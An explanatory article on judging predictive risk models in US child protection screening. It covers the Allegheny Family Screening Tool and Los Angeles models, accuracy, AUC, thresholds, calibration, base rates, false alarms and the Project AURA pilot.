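# How to evaluate predictive risk models in child welfare: accuracy, thresholds, base rates and effects on children

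## Child protection screening and the models that score it

Child protection agencies are public bodies that respond to reports of adults abusing or neglecting children. In the United States, each state runs its own system, sometimes through its counties, and investigates only some of the reports it receives. Since 2016, a small number of agencies have given their staff a predictive risk model, a statistical model that uses administrative records to estimate the chance of a later event for a child or family. The event is usually removal, which means taking the child from home into foster care. Agencies and developers mostly defend these models by citing how accurately they predict that event, but accuracy alone does not show whether the models lead to better decisions or safer children.

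### From the hotline to the court

A referral is a report to a child welfare agency alleging that a child is suffering abuse or neglect. For example, a teacher might call a hotline to say that a pupil keeps coming to school hungry and unwashed. School staff make about a fifth of the referrals that agencies accept for a response, and police and other legal staff make another fifth, according to the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023* (2025), the federal compilation of state figures.

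A hotline worker, the screener, then decides whether to screen the referral in, which normally sends it for investigation, or screen it out, which closes it without one. Screeners close a referral when it does not concern abuse or neglect, contains too little information to act on, or is better handled by another agency. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, agencies received an estimated 4,365,000 referrals and screened in 47.1 percent of them, down from 57.6 percent in 2017. The 2024 figures come from that year's federal report, as cited in Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a post on a blog critical of the recent retreat from intervention. The post attributes the decline to changes in policy and practice, which is plausible because the figures depend heavily on local rules. For example, Vermont recorded 169.1 referrals per 1,000 children and Hawaii 19.2.

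If the screener passes on the teacher's call, an investigator visits the home, talks to the family and to people who know the child, and decides whether the evidence supports the allegation. A finding that it does is called a substantiation. Some states instead send lower-risk families to an "alternative response", which offers help and makes no finding. Of the children who received either response in 2024, 15.8 percent were found to be maltreated. That percentage is a poor guide to how many had actually been maltreated. Child Welfare Monitor points out that Maine's rate of confirmed victims is more than ten times New Jersey's, a far larger gap than any plausible difference in how often children are maltreated in the two states.

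Services, such as treatment or parenting support, may follow whether or not the investigator substantiates anything. In 2023, 56.0 percent of the confirmed victims and 19.9 percent of the other children received them. Removal is much rarer. The Children's Bureau counted about 145,000 children who entered foster care during or soon after the agency's response, roughly one in twenty of those whom agencies had looked into. More than a quarter of the 145,000 had no confirmed finding of maltreatment, and about four-fifths of the children with a confirmed finding did not enter foster care. These shares are approximate because the counts include some children twice. Child Trends' *State-level Data for Understanding Child Welfare in the United States* (2026) reports 167,730 entries to foster care for any reason in fiscal 2024. Substantiation and removal record different conclusions by an agency,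 and children often have one without the other.

### Checklists and models

When a call comes in, the screener has a short account from one person and, often, a long file. Most American agencies give the screener a form to help with the decision. The best-known family of forms is Structured Decision Making (SDM), and about two-thirds of states use a version of its risk tool, according to a 2024 research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. Kentucky uses an SDM tool at intake. The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky* (2026) lists the tool's steps in order: pre-screening, the allegations, a preliminary decision, consultation, a final decision, and how soon someone must respond. Screeners use a form like this mainly to check whether the allegation fits the state's criteria. SDM also has a separate family risk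 assessment, in which a worker answers set questions and the answers add up to a level of risk.

A predictive risk model does the same adding up with different materials. Its developers take several years of old referrals. For each one they collect what the agency's databases already held on the day of the call (the inputs) and whether the chosen event followed within a set period (the target). A fitting procedure then finds the weights that best reproduce the pattern. In a standard logistic regression, where *p* is the estimated chance of the event, the result has this form:

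log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is an input, such as the number of earlier referrals, and each b is its weight. With hundreds of inputs, some weights will reflect chance patterns in the old data. Developers often guard against this with LASSO, a version of regression that penalizes the total size of the weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero. When a new referral arrives, the computer looks up the x's and calculates *p* without anyone filling in a form.

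Compared with a checklist, a predictive model uses far more inputs, takes them from records instead of a worker's answers, and usually gets its weights from the agency's own past cases, though some checklists also took their weights from statistical studies. The federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF) argues in *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) that manual tools are slow, prone to error and barely predictive. ACF is promoting predictive models, so its brief calls for some caution, but some evidence supports its position. In a California comparison that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarises, 74.9 percent of the children whom a model placed in its top 7 percent later entered foster care, compared with 50.3 percent of an equally large group at the top of the SDM risk assessment. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, the lead author of that comparison,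 also helped to design the Allegheny model.

Unlike a form, the model is limited to what is in the databases. The teacher's description of the child this morning may be the most telling fact in the case, but it has no effect on *p* unless someone has coded it as an input.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool is the most closely studied model, and was the first of its kind in child protection. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million people, began using it in August 2016. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) is the fullest recent account. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan were on the team that built the tool.

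Pennsylvania sorts every call into one of two legal classes before the county handles it. Child Protective Services referrals allege abuse as state law defines it, and the county must investigate all of them. General Protective Services referrals mostly allege neglect, and screeners choose which ones to investigate. The hungry pupil would fall into this second class, where the most common allegation is inadequate physical care. The tool scores both classes, but screeners use the score only when deciding on General Protective Services referrals. Between 2010 and September 2019, they sent 44 percent of these referrals to investigation. Child Welfare Monitor notes that Pennsylvania received 176,496 General Protective Services referrals in 2024, compared with 41,070 Child Protective Services referrals, and that federal data leave out the entire General Protective Services class.

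Before the tool was introduced, screeners could look up a family's history in the county's Data Warehouse, which links records from many public systems. The county gave them little guidance on how to weigh what they found and had no way to check whether they had looked. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that screeners sent nearly half of the lowest-risk cases to investigation and closed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. "Risk" here presumably means the model's own score, calculated afterwards for old referrals. If so, the figures show that the screeners and the model disagreed, but not which was right.

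The developers built the first version using nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014 and 800 candidate inputs. It predicted whether a child would be referred again and whether the child would be removed from home. The county later dropped the re-referral target, reasoning that a high score on it might reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Since November 2018, the model's weights have come from LASSO regression.

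To use the tool, the screener records the allegations, checks who lives in the household and runs the model. The model uses records about everyone named in the referral, including the parents, the alleged perpetrator and the other children. The inputs cover earlier referrals and other dealings with child protection, involvement with the courts, the jail and other county systems, and information from the child's birth record. Race is not an input. For each child in the home, the model estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal within two years if the county screens the referral in. The estimate is converted to a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20 (highest), and the screener sees only the highest score among the children. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing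 harm within two years". This description is too loose, because the model predicts court-ordered removal.

When a family scores 18 or more and the household includes a child under 16, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" notice instead of the score. (Accounts differ slightly on whether a child of exactly 16 counts.) The default is then to investigate, and the screener needs a supervisor's explicit approval to close the referral. For families with low scores and no young children, a "low-risk protocol" makes screening out the default, but the screener can depart from it without approval. The cut-offs for the low-risk protocol have changed over the years. In April 2024, it covered scores of 1 to 12 in households where every child was at least seven. When neither protocol applies, the screener sees the score but gets no recommendation. The county says supervisors regularly override the defaults.

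Investigators and caseworkers never see the score, so it cannot directly influence a later decision to remove a child. It affects removals indirectly by influencing which families the county investigates, because a family that the county does not investigate is unlikely to lose a child to foster care.

### Other users in 2026

Few agencies have followed. ACF gathered 21 state and local agencies in December 2025 to discuss such models, but only four of the states represented had counties that used them, according to StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*. The advocacy group Safe and Stable Futures, which wants more agencies to use them, lists seven users in 2026: Allegheny and Northampton counties in Pennsylvania; Arapahoe, Douglas and Larimer counties in Colorado; Los Angeles County; and the state of Idaho. More agencies may start using them, since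 ACF announced $6 million for pilots in May 2026 (ACF, 2026).

These agencies do not all use the score in the same way. Los Angeles runs its model on referrals that screeners have already sent for investigation (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2026, *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model*). The model has 292 inputs and, like Allegheny's, predicts removal within two years. If a referral scores in the top tenth and involves a child of ten or younger, the investigation gets closer supervision. Since July 2025, three offices have also used scores in the bottom half, together with several other criteria, to identify investigations that managers might safely call off. A single figure for the model's accuracy covers both mistakes at the top of the scale, which waste a supervisor's time or subject a family to more scrutiny, and mistakes at the bottom, which may leave a child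 in danger.

### A county in numbers

The basic measures are easier to explain with a hypothetical county that receives 10,000 referrals, each counted as one case. In 500 of these cases, a removal follows within two years, so the base rate, the share of all cases in which the predicted event occurs, is 5 percent. This is a realistic order of magnitude. In Allegheny, Rittenhouse and colleagues found that 5.4 percent of General Protective Services referrals were followed by a removal within three months.

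The county's model gives each referral a score, and the county flags referrals that score at or above a threshold it chooses. Each referral falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it was flagged and what happened later.

| | Removal followed | No removal followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 true positives | 1,900 false positives | 2,200 |
| Not flagged | 200 false negatives | 7,600 true negatives | 7,800 |
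| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the event that the model flags, here 300 of 500, or 60 percent. Specificity is the share of cases without the event that it does not flag, here 7,600 of 9,500, or 80 percent. Both measures group cases by outcome, but a screener sees the flag without knowing what will happen over the next two years. The screener therefore needs the positive predictive value, also called precision, which is the share of flagged cases in which the event occurs, here 300 of 2,200, or 13.6 percent. Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold, because a lower one would flag more of the 500 cases with the event and more of the 9,500 without it. Developers often prefer to report the AUC, which measures how well the scores rank cases across all thresholds, and sometimes calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed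 frequencies.

All of these figures compare a prediction with a later record, so they don't show what the county would do differently with the model. The table doesn't record which families screeners would have chosen to investigate without a score. They might have picked out most of the 300 referrals the model correctly flagged, or missed half of them. The table also doesn't show the effects of an investigation, which may spare a child an injury or may put a frightened family through weeks of questions for nothing. Of the flagged referrals, 1,900 never lead to a removal. The 500 removals are also an imperfect measure of harm, because the authorities decide on removals and a child can be harmed at home without being removed. The model could protect children in one county and only add work for investigators in another with the same table, so a county needs more than these counts to judge whether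 using the model is better than not using it.

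## What accuracy and AUC show about a model

Accuracy, the simplest measure of a model, is the share of cases it classifies correctly. In the hypothetical county, the model correctly flagged 300 referrals that led to a removal and correctly did not flag 7,600 that did not lead to one, so it was right about 7,900 of the 10,000, or 79 percent. A rule that flags nobody would be more accurate, at 95 percent, because 9,500 of the referrals did not lead to a removal. But it would miss all 500 that did, so it would be of no use to a screener.

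If one referral in ten leads to a removal, an agency can reach 90 percent accuracy by flagging nobody. Statisticians call this the accuracy paradox. It occurs whenever the event is rare, because accuracy then depends mostly on the many cases in which the event doesn't happen. Accuracy also gives a missed removal and a needless flag the same weight.

### Ranking and the ROC curve

Developers of child welfare models usually report the AUC first, rather than accuracy. Suppose someone draws one referral at random from the 500 that led to a removal and another from the 9,500 that did not. The AUC is the chance that the model gave the first a higher score, with a tie counting as half. A rule that flags nobody gives every referral the same score, so every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

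AUC stands for "area under the curve", meaning the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. To draw it, an analyst sets the threshold so high that the model flags nobody, then lowers it step by step until the model flags everybody. At each step, the analyst plots sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false positive rate (the share of cases without a removal that the model flags) on the horizontal axis. A model that ranks every removal above every other case produces a line that runs straight up the left side and then along the top, with an area of 1 beneath it. Random scores produce a diagonal line, with an area of 0.5.

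The county's threshold gives one point on its curve, 20 percent across and 60 percent up. If screeners saw only whether a referral had a flag, the curve would consist of two straight lines meeting at that point, and the area would be:

AUC = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 = (0.60 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.70

A finer score would usually do better than 0.70, because it also ranks families within the flagged and unflagged groups.

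Researchers took up the AUC in the 1980s to reduce a whole ROC curve to one number. It spread through machine learning in the 1990s, partly because accuracy is a poor measure for rare events and partly because many researchers thought it too hard to quantify how serious each kind of error was. This history comes from *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023), the most thorough critique of the measure's use in public agencies. Three of its five authors worked at the American Civil Liberties Union, which has criticized some government risk tools. *The Misuse of AUC* argues that agencies treat the AUC as proof of a model's quality when it is not sufficient proof, though the paper does not object to the measure itself.

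### A ten-case example

In their opening example, two classifiers rank the same ten cases, five with the event (+) and five without it (−). Each classifier flags the five cases it ranks highest.

| | Not flagged, lowest score first | Flagged, highest score last | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | − − − + + | − − + + + | 0.84 | 60% |
| Classifier B | + − − − − | + + + + − | 0.64 | 80% |

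Pairing each of the five events with each of the five non-events gives 25 pairs. A puts 21 of them in the right order (21/25 = 0.84) and B only 16 (0.64). B ranks one event at the very bottom and one non-event at the very top, which puts nine pairs in the wrong order but only two cases on the wrong side of the cut-off. A's errors are small and near the middle, so only four pairs are in the wrong order, even though four cases are on the wrong side of the cut-off.

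The example puts A at a slight disadvantage because its cut-off is poorly placed. Moving the cut-off down two places would raise A's accuracy to 80 percent, the same as B's. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues give a second example that doesn't depend on a poorly placed cut-off. In it, a classifier with an AUC of 0.88 reaches at most 80 percent accuracy, while one with an AUC of 0.84 reaches 90 percent.

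So a higher AUC does not guarantee higher accuracy. But accuracy is a poor standard for rare events, and in the county it would favor flagging nobody, so this objection to the AUC is weaker than it may seem. A narrower objection does apply to child protection, because a model can rank families better overall and still rank them worse around the score at which the agency acts.

### Thresholds

Agencies act at only one or two thresholds on the risk scale. Allegheny's high-risk protocol starts at 18 out of 20, and Los Angeles gives extra supervision to the highest-scoring tenth of cases. The AUC, however, averages over every possible threshold, including many that no agency would consider.

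Two flags with the same AUC can therefore differ greatly in how many referrals they flag and how many removals they miss. The county's flag has a sensitivity of 60 percent and a specificity of 80 percent. A second flag with a sensitivity of 45 percent and a specificity of 95 percent would also have an AUC of 0.70, but it would flag 700 referrals instead of 2,200 and miss 275 removals instead of 200. A county with few supervisors might well prefer the second flag, but a county where a child had just died might not. The choice depends on how bad a missed removal is compared with a needless flag, which Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues argue is a question for policymakers. In practice, they say, developers tend to choose the model by its AUC and only then set the thresholds. An easy remedy is to publish the ROC curve, or the sensitivity and specificity at each threshold under consideration.

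The AUC also stays the same when the event becomes rarer, although the share of flags that are correct falls. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violence, estimates that for a tool with an AUC of 0.70, about a quarter of flags are correct if 10% of people go on to be violent, and about a tenth are correct if 3% do.

### Noise

A developer calculates the AUC from a sample of past cases, and another sample would give a slightly different figure. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues warn that the variation is large when the event is rare. A standard formula from 1982, which they use, gives its size. If *A* is the AUC, *n*₁ the number of cases with the event and *n*₀ the number without, the standard error is:

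SE = √{ [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*n*₁*n*₀) }

where *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*).

The precision of an AUC estimate depends more on the number of removals than on the number of referrals. For an AUC of 0.76, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.78 in the hypothetical county, which has 500 removals among 10,000 referrals. In a small county with 50 removals among 1,000 referrals, it runs from 0.68 to 0.84, a range that includes both mediocre and very good models. If 500 of those 1,000 referrals had led to a removal, the interval would narrow to between 0.73 and 0.79. The true uncertainty is probably greater in all three cases, because the formula assumes independent cases and child welfare data include many siblings and repeat referrals.

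Noise is a modest problem when a large agency tests a model on all its referrals, but a serious one in a small county or when analysts split a large county's cases into small groups.

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues also claim that the AUC does not reliably indicate how many errors a model makes. They calculate that when half of all cases have the event, a 10 percent error rate corresponds to an average AUC of 0.90. When only one case in ten has it, the same error rate corresponds to an average AUC of 0.50. The calculation is sound if all errors are equally likely, as they assume. But when one case in ten has the event, flagging nobody would also produce a 10 percent error rate and an AUC of 0.50, so the mismatch is a stronger reason to doubt the error rate than the AUC.

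### The figures for child welfare models

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues report an AUC of 0.83 for Los Angeles, in a sample where 13.8 percent of children were removed. One version of the Allegheny tool had an AUC of 0.76, and about one child in eight was removed within two years. In Douglas County, Colorado, the AUC ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 depending on the type of model, and probably about 10 percent of children were removed. Developers in all three places used the AUC to judge how well the models performed, and they also reported other measures. In Los Angeles and Allegheny, they also used the AUC to choose between candidate models and to compare performance across racial groups.

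The critique shows that these figures leave important questions open, but not that any of the three counties picked the wrong model or that the models rank families badly. An AUC of 0.76 means that if we pair a child who was later removed with one who was not, the removed child has the higher score about three times out of four, so the scores do provide real information about removal.

### The case for the AUC

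A score must rank families by risk to be useful, however well the agency trains its staff or sets its thresholds. The AUC directly tests whether it does. The AUC is also useful when an agency has not yet chosen a threshold or expects to change one, as Allegheny has done several times with its low-risk protocol.

The AUC is also useful where base rates differ from place to place. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation for Binary Classification* (2024) compared how different measures ranked six models on 156 datasets in which the event was more or less common. The models' order changed least under the AUC. However, a consistent measure can still give a higher score to a model that does worse at the agency's threshold.

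The most important argument for using a model is that screeners will decide on every call with or without one, so it should be judged by whether it ranks families better than what they use now. Zhu, Pan and Zhao (2025), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Risk Assessment Tools in Child Health and Well-Being*, pooled 28 studies of 27 tools, covering 136,700 people. The average AUC was 0.686. Checklists based on expert consensus did worst, at 0.580. Actuarial tools, which combine answers using a statistical formula, reached 0.662, though the gap between these two groups could have been due to chance. Tools that guide professionals' judgment but leave the conclusion to them did best, at 0.751.

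AUCs of 0.76 and 0.83 compare well with these numbers, but they don't necessarily show that the tools are better, because an AUC also depends on the families and outcomes studied. These differed between studies, and some tools screened the general population while others assessed families already known to be at high risk. Only one of the 27 tools ran on a computer without a person filling in answers. It was an early model from New Zealand with an AUC of 0.76, and its margin of error was so wide that it may have predicted no better than chance. Reviewers also disagree about which kind of tool is best. *Predicting child maltreatment* (Van der Put and colleagues, 2017), an earlier meta-analysis, had a similar overall result but found that actuarial tools performed better than guided judgment.

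Evidence on unaided judgment is older and broader. Zhu and colleagues cite a review of 136 studies by Grove and Meehl, who concluded that "the vast majority of studies favor actuarial methods". They also cite a 2015 review of risk assessment tools that had mixed results, as some studies found clinical judgment equally good. A county can therefore presume that formulas predict better, but it would do well to check this on its own cases.

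Machine-learning models have a separate literature. *A Systematic Review of Sophisticated Predictive and Prescriptive Analytics in Child Welfare* (Hall, Sage and colleagues, 2023) found 15 studies published between 2010 and early 2020. Ten reported an AUC, which ranged from 0.69 to 0.99 for the best models. The 0.99 came from a model that predicted which foster children would not reach a permanent legal home, a different task from screening calls. Of the 13 studies that Hall and colleagues could grade, seven had "good" or "excellent" models. Such labels depend on the scale, so Allegheny's AUC of 0.76 is "fair" on the one Hall and colleagues used and a "large" effect on the one Zhu and colleagues used.

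Some of the results in the review are probably too high. A model can fit chance patterns in the data used to build it, so developers should test it on other cases. Four of the 15 studies did not report how they had done this, and one tested its model on the data used to build it. Studies that tried more algorithms also tended to report better performance. Trying more methods can produce a better model, but the best of twelve results on one test set will also look better than it is, because chance partly determines which result comes out best. The usual safeguard is to choose the model using one set of cases and measure its performance on another.

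Only two of the 15 models were meant for use in a particular setting, and Hall and colleagues judged the studies too few and too varied to compare the models with other ways of making decisions. One study did make its own comparison, reporting that its algorithm was about 90 percent accurate in picking out cases for court or court-ordered services, against 60 percent for the existing process. The 60 percent figure counted every referral with an unfounded allegation as a mistake, so the two figures describe different tasks.

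A better design scores the same children with both methods and compares high-risk groups of equal size. The California comparison of a predictive model with the SDM risk assessment did this. The model clearly outperformed the SDM assessment, which is stronger evidence for the model than any AUC alone.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. Among referrals given a 10 percent chance of removal, for example, about 10 percent should lead to removal. To check calibration, an analyst groups referrals by predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each group with the share of its referrals that led to removal.

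A model can rank families well and still give them the wrong probabilities. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues show this by halving all the scores of a well-fitted model. Suppose the original model correctly gives one family a 40 percent chance of removal and another 10 percent. The altered model gives them 20 and 5 percent. All families stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change, but every probability is now wrong. If the agency treats anything above 30 percent as high risk, the first family drops out of that group. A model can also give accurate probabilities without ranking families at all. If it gave all 10,000 referrals in the county a 5 percent chance, it would be perfectly calibrated, since 500 of them lead to a removal, but its AUC would be 0.5.

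Calibration matters when a supervisor reads a score as a probability or the agency states its threshold as one. An agency that only picks out the top tenth of families needs just the ranking. Calibration can also worsen over time. If a county starts removing half as many children, an old model will overstate everyone's chance of removal even if it still ranks them well. Analysts can often correct this by rescaling the probabilities against recent cases. Rescaling can't fix a bad ranking, which is a reason to look at the AUC first.

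Newer methods have not solved the problem. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) tested models pretrained on many tables of data so that they can make predictions from a new one with little tuning. It used simulations of medical prediction in which the researchers had set each case's true risk, and it concluded that these models are not an easy route to calibrated predictions. The simulations also illustrate a limit that matters for child welfare. The researchers arranged the data so that, with an event rate of 10 percent, the true risk itself had an AUC of 0.80. If we pair each person who had the event with each person who did not, even a flawless model would have ranked one pair in five in the wrong order, because some people at low risk have the event and many people at high risk do not.

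### How predictable are families?

Nobody knows how accurate predictions in child protection can get, but sociologists have tested how well rich data predict other events in family life. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used data on thousands of American children, many born to unmarried mothers, from birth to age nine to try to predict six outcomes at age 15. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* that the best predictions were not very accurate and only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model. The size of the errors depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique.

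For school grades, the best model had an R² of 0.19. On this scale, 0 is no better than predicting the average for every child and 1 is perfect. To find out why it was so low, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families, including many whose children had done much better or worse than predicted. They organized what they heard around a standard result in statistics. If *Y* is the outcome, *X* the recorded information and *f*(*X*) the prediction, then:

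average of (*Y* − *f*(*X*))² = average variance of *Y* among people with the same *X* + average of (*f*(*X*) − mean of *Y* given *X*)²

The first term on the right is irreducible error. People with identical records can have different outcomes, and no algorithm using only those records can tell them apart. The second term is learning error, the gap between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for people with that record.

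The interviews gave examples of irreducible error. A boy called Charles in the study had a predicted grade average of 3.15 and reported 1.75. That term he was attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games instead, and his grades recovered once his mother found out. Lola did better than predicted, with an average of 3.75 rather than 3.04. Her mother was involved in dangerous illegal activities, but an elderly neighbor looked after her each morning and her grandparents helped her into a better school. The survey data did not show how much this network did for her. Hennessey had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the lowest option, but the two fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out. Child protection files have the same kinds of gap, because they cannot include future events, such as a violent partner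 moving in, and rarely include informal support, such as help from a neighbor.

Training a model on records from more families reduces learning error but not irreducible error. More facts about each family reduce irreducible error but can increase learning error, because the model then has many more combinations of facts to learn from the same number of cases.

The Challenge covered only six outcomes, which might have been unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 percent of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The median gain in R² over a regression on a single variable was 0.01, and even among the most predictable tenth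 of outcomes it was 0.06.

These results do not transfer directly to a model like Allegheny's. Cantrell and colleagues note that agencies often have far more cases and predict over shorter periods, both of which should help. But administrative records may contain weaker predictors than a survey designed by researchers, and a model in use has to predict a later period, when the old patterns may have changed. Lundberg and colleagues expect better predictions over very short periods and for outcomes whose earlier values are a good guide to later ones. Child welfare models partly meet the second condition because they draw heavily on a family's earlier dealings with the agency.

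A model can also have a low R² and a respectable AUC. Converting the hypothetical county's flag into calibrated probabilities (13.6 percent for flagged referrals and 2.6 percent for the rest) gives an R² of only about 0.04, although the AUC is 0.70. The flag sorts families into groups with quite different rates of removal, but it predicts very poorly what will happen to any one family. A manager may find it useful for deciding where to send the most experienced investigators, but a screener who reads a high score as a forecast about a particular family has misunderstood it.

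Agencies could easily run the one-variable comparison themselves. Before adopting a model with hundreds of inputs, a county could check how much better the model ranks families than a count of their earlier referrals does. If the gain is small, the count has the advantage that staff and parents can understand it.

Even a large gain in accuracy may not improve results. Lundberg and colleagues advise decision-makers to focus less on accuracy and more on whether decisions informed by the predictions improve outcomes. For example, Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts predicted individual students' outcomes accurately, as measured by AUC and other metrics. But in a 2023 evaluation cited by Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, Perdomo and colleagues found that the system had no effect on graduation rates.

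## Working out how many flagged families are false alarms

In the hypothetical county, 1,900 of the 2,200 flagged referrals did not lead to a removal, so about 86 percent of the flags were false alarms. Developers can report sensitivity, specificity and AUC without giving this percentage. Readers can't work it out from those three measures alone because it also depends on the base rate, which varies with the place, the year and the event the model predicts.

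### The formula

Call the base rate *p*. A removal follows a share *p* of all referrals, and the model flags a fraction of these equal to its sensitivity. No removal follows the other 1 − *p*, but the model flags some of those too, a fraction equal to 1 − specificity. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags:

precision = (sensitivity × *p*) / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

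In the county, correct flags make up 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03 of all referrals and false alarms make up 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19, so precision is 0.03/0.22, or 13.6 percent. The table holds sensitivity at 60 percent and specificity at 80 percent and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | Correct flags per 10,000 referrals | False alarms per 10,000 referrals | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,200 | 1,600 | 43% |
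| 5% | 300 | 1,900 | 14% |
| 2% | 120 | 1,960 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 1,998 | 0.3% |

As the event gets rarer, the correct flags all but vanish, while the false alarms increase slightly.

The same calculation is quicker in odds. A flag multiplies the odds of the event by the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). The county's model has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.20 = 3. The odds of a removal are 1 to 19 before the flag and 3 to 19 after it, which is again a probability of 3/22, or 13.6 percent.

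### An argument from the 1950s

Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a psychological test is efficient only if it allows more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. The county's flag fails this standard, since flagging nobody is right 95 percent of the time. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 3 fails at any base rate below 25 percent, because more than half of its flags are then wrong. The standard amounts to accuracy and has the same weakness when events are rare. It is harder to dismiss their complaint that researchers could seldom check whether a test met the standard, because base rates were ["virtually never reported"].

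Light (1973) applied this kind of reasoning to child abuse policy, analyzing national health screening, education in child rearing, and profiles of abusive families that would let agencies offer preventive help. Light argued that even incomplete data are often enough to judge a policy's likely effect before it is adopted. Daniel (1977), in *Child Abuse Screening*, worked through a hypothetical national screening program at several assumed rates of abuse. Daniel concluded that, at every rate, the program's errors would have left it with little practical use and an "unacceptably large social cost".

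Daniel also asked whether all of those errors were real. A clinician may have misdiagnosed the family, and the categories of abuse and accident may overlap. Modern false positives are also ambiguous, since a child who stays at home may still be in danger.

### Why models of child deaths do worst

At a base rate of 0.1 percent, a model would need a likelihood ratio of 999 for half of its flags to be correct. With a sensitivity of 60 percent, that means a specificity of 99.94 percent. Nobody predicts human behavior that well. The closest parallel is suicide, which researchers have studied much more. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (2025), a meta-analysis, found likelihood ratios of 6 to 10. About 2 percent of people discharged from hospital after self-harm die by suicide within a year, so at those ratios 11 to 17 percent of flags in this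 group would be correct. In the general population, where the rate is 0.01 percent, at most one flag in a thousand would be correct.

Rare events also make a model harder to build. *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction* (Fanshawe and Fazel, 2021) cites a rule of thumb that developers need at least ten events for every risk factor they examine, then describes a study that examined 2,978 factors with 222 suicide attempts. Linking more databases can supply more events for training, but it does not make the event more common among the people a model scores, so the shortage of correct flags remains.

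Reviews that begin with a death can easily hide how many flagged families are false alarms. In 2016 an 11-year-old boy died in Los Angeles, allegedly from abuse or neglect, after four investigations in which the SDM checklist had rated his family at high risk of another referral. The county's supervisors asked for a review of its risk tools. Nash (2017), in *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making and Predictive Analytics*, concluded that the checklist seemed to have "got it right" in this case. Nash, a retired judge who ran the county's Office of Child Protection, also looked at the families of other children who had died. Their ratings were high or very high in 142 cases and low or moderate in 112.

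Those counts give a sensitivity of 56 percent, but they can't be used to calculate precision because the analysis left out every family rated high risk whose child came to no serious harm. Nash acknowledged that studying only bad outcomes limited the conclusions.

### Los Angeles and Project AURA

Los Angeles County had already tried to predict such tragedies directly. It developed Project AURA (Approach to Understanding Risk Assessment) with the software company SAS to give each child a score from 0 to 1,000. The pilot ended in October 2014. According to Nash, AURA correctly identified 171 children and wrongly gave high scores to 3,829, so 4.3 percent of its flags were correct. Nash feared that so many false positives would overwhelm the agency and objected that SAS kept the model's workings secret, and the county dropped the project.

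*Supervisors Are Right to Push L.A. County on Replacing SDM*, a column in The Chronicle of Social Change, supported replacing the checklist and presented the same test as a major success. It reported that, among families with at least one earlier referral, flagging the highest-scoring tenth of referrals would have caught 171 critical incidents, or 76 percent of the deaths and severe injuries.

The two accounts are consistent. If Nash's 4,000 flags were that top tenth, the test covered about 40,000 cases, and about 225 of them ended in a critical incident. The base rate was then 0.56 percent, the sensitivity 76 percent and the specificity about 90 percent. These figures give a likelihood ratio of nearly 8, against 3 for the hypothetical county's flag. AURA ranked children well, but critical incidents were too rare for most of its flags to be right. In the sample for Los Angeles's later model,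 which predicts removal, the base rate was 13.8 percent, and a flag with AURA's sensitivity and specificity would be correct about 56 percent of the time.

Public descriptions of the test obscured this. LAist, a local news site, reported that the algorithm accurately identified the highest-risk children "76 percent of the time", which most readers would take to mean that three in four flags were correct. The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR), an advocacy group critical of child protection agencies, overstated the false positive rate. Its *Los Angeles County quietly drops its first child welfare predictive analytics experiment* (2017) gave AURA a "95 percent false positive rate". About 95 percent of the flags were wrong, but the false positive rate is the share of children without a critical incident whom the model flagged, and that share was about 10 percent in the reconstruction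 above.

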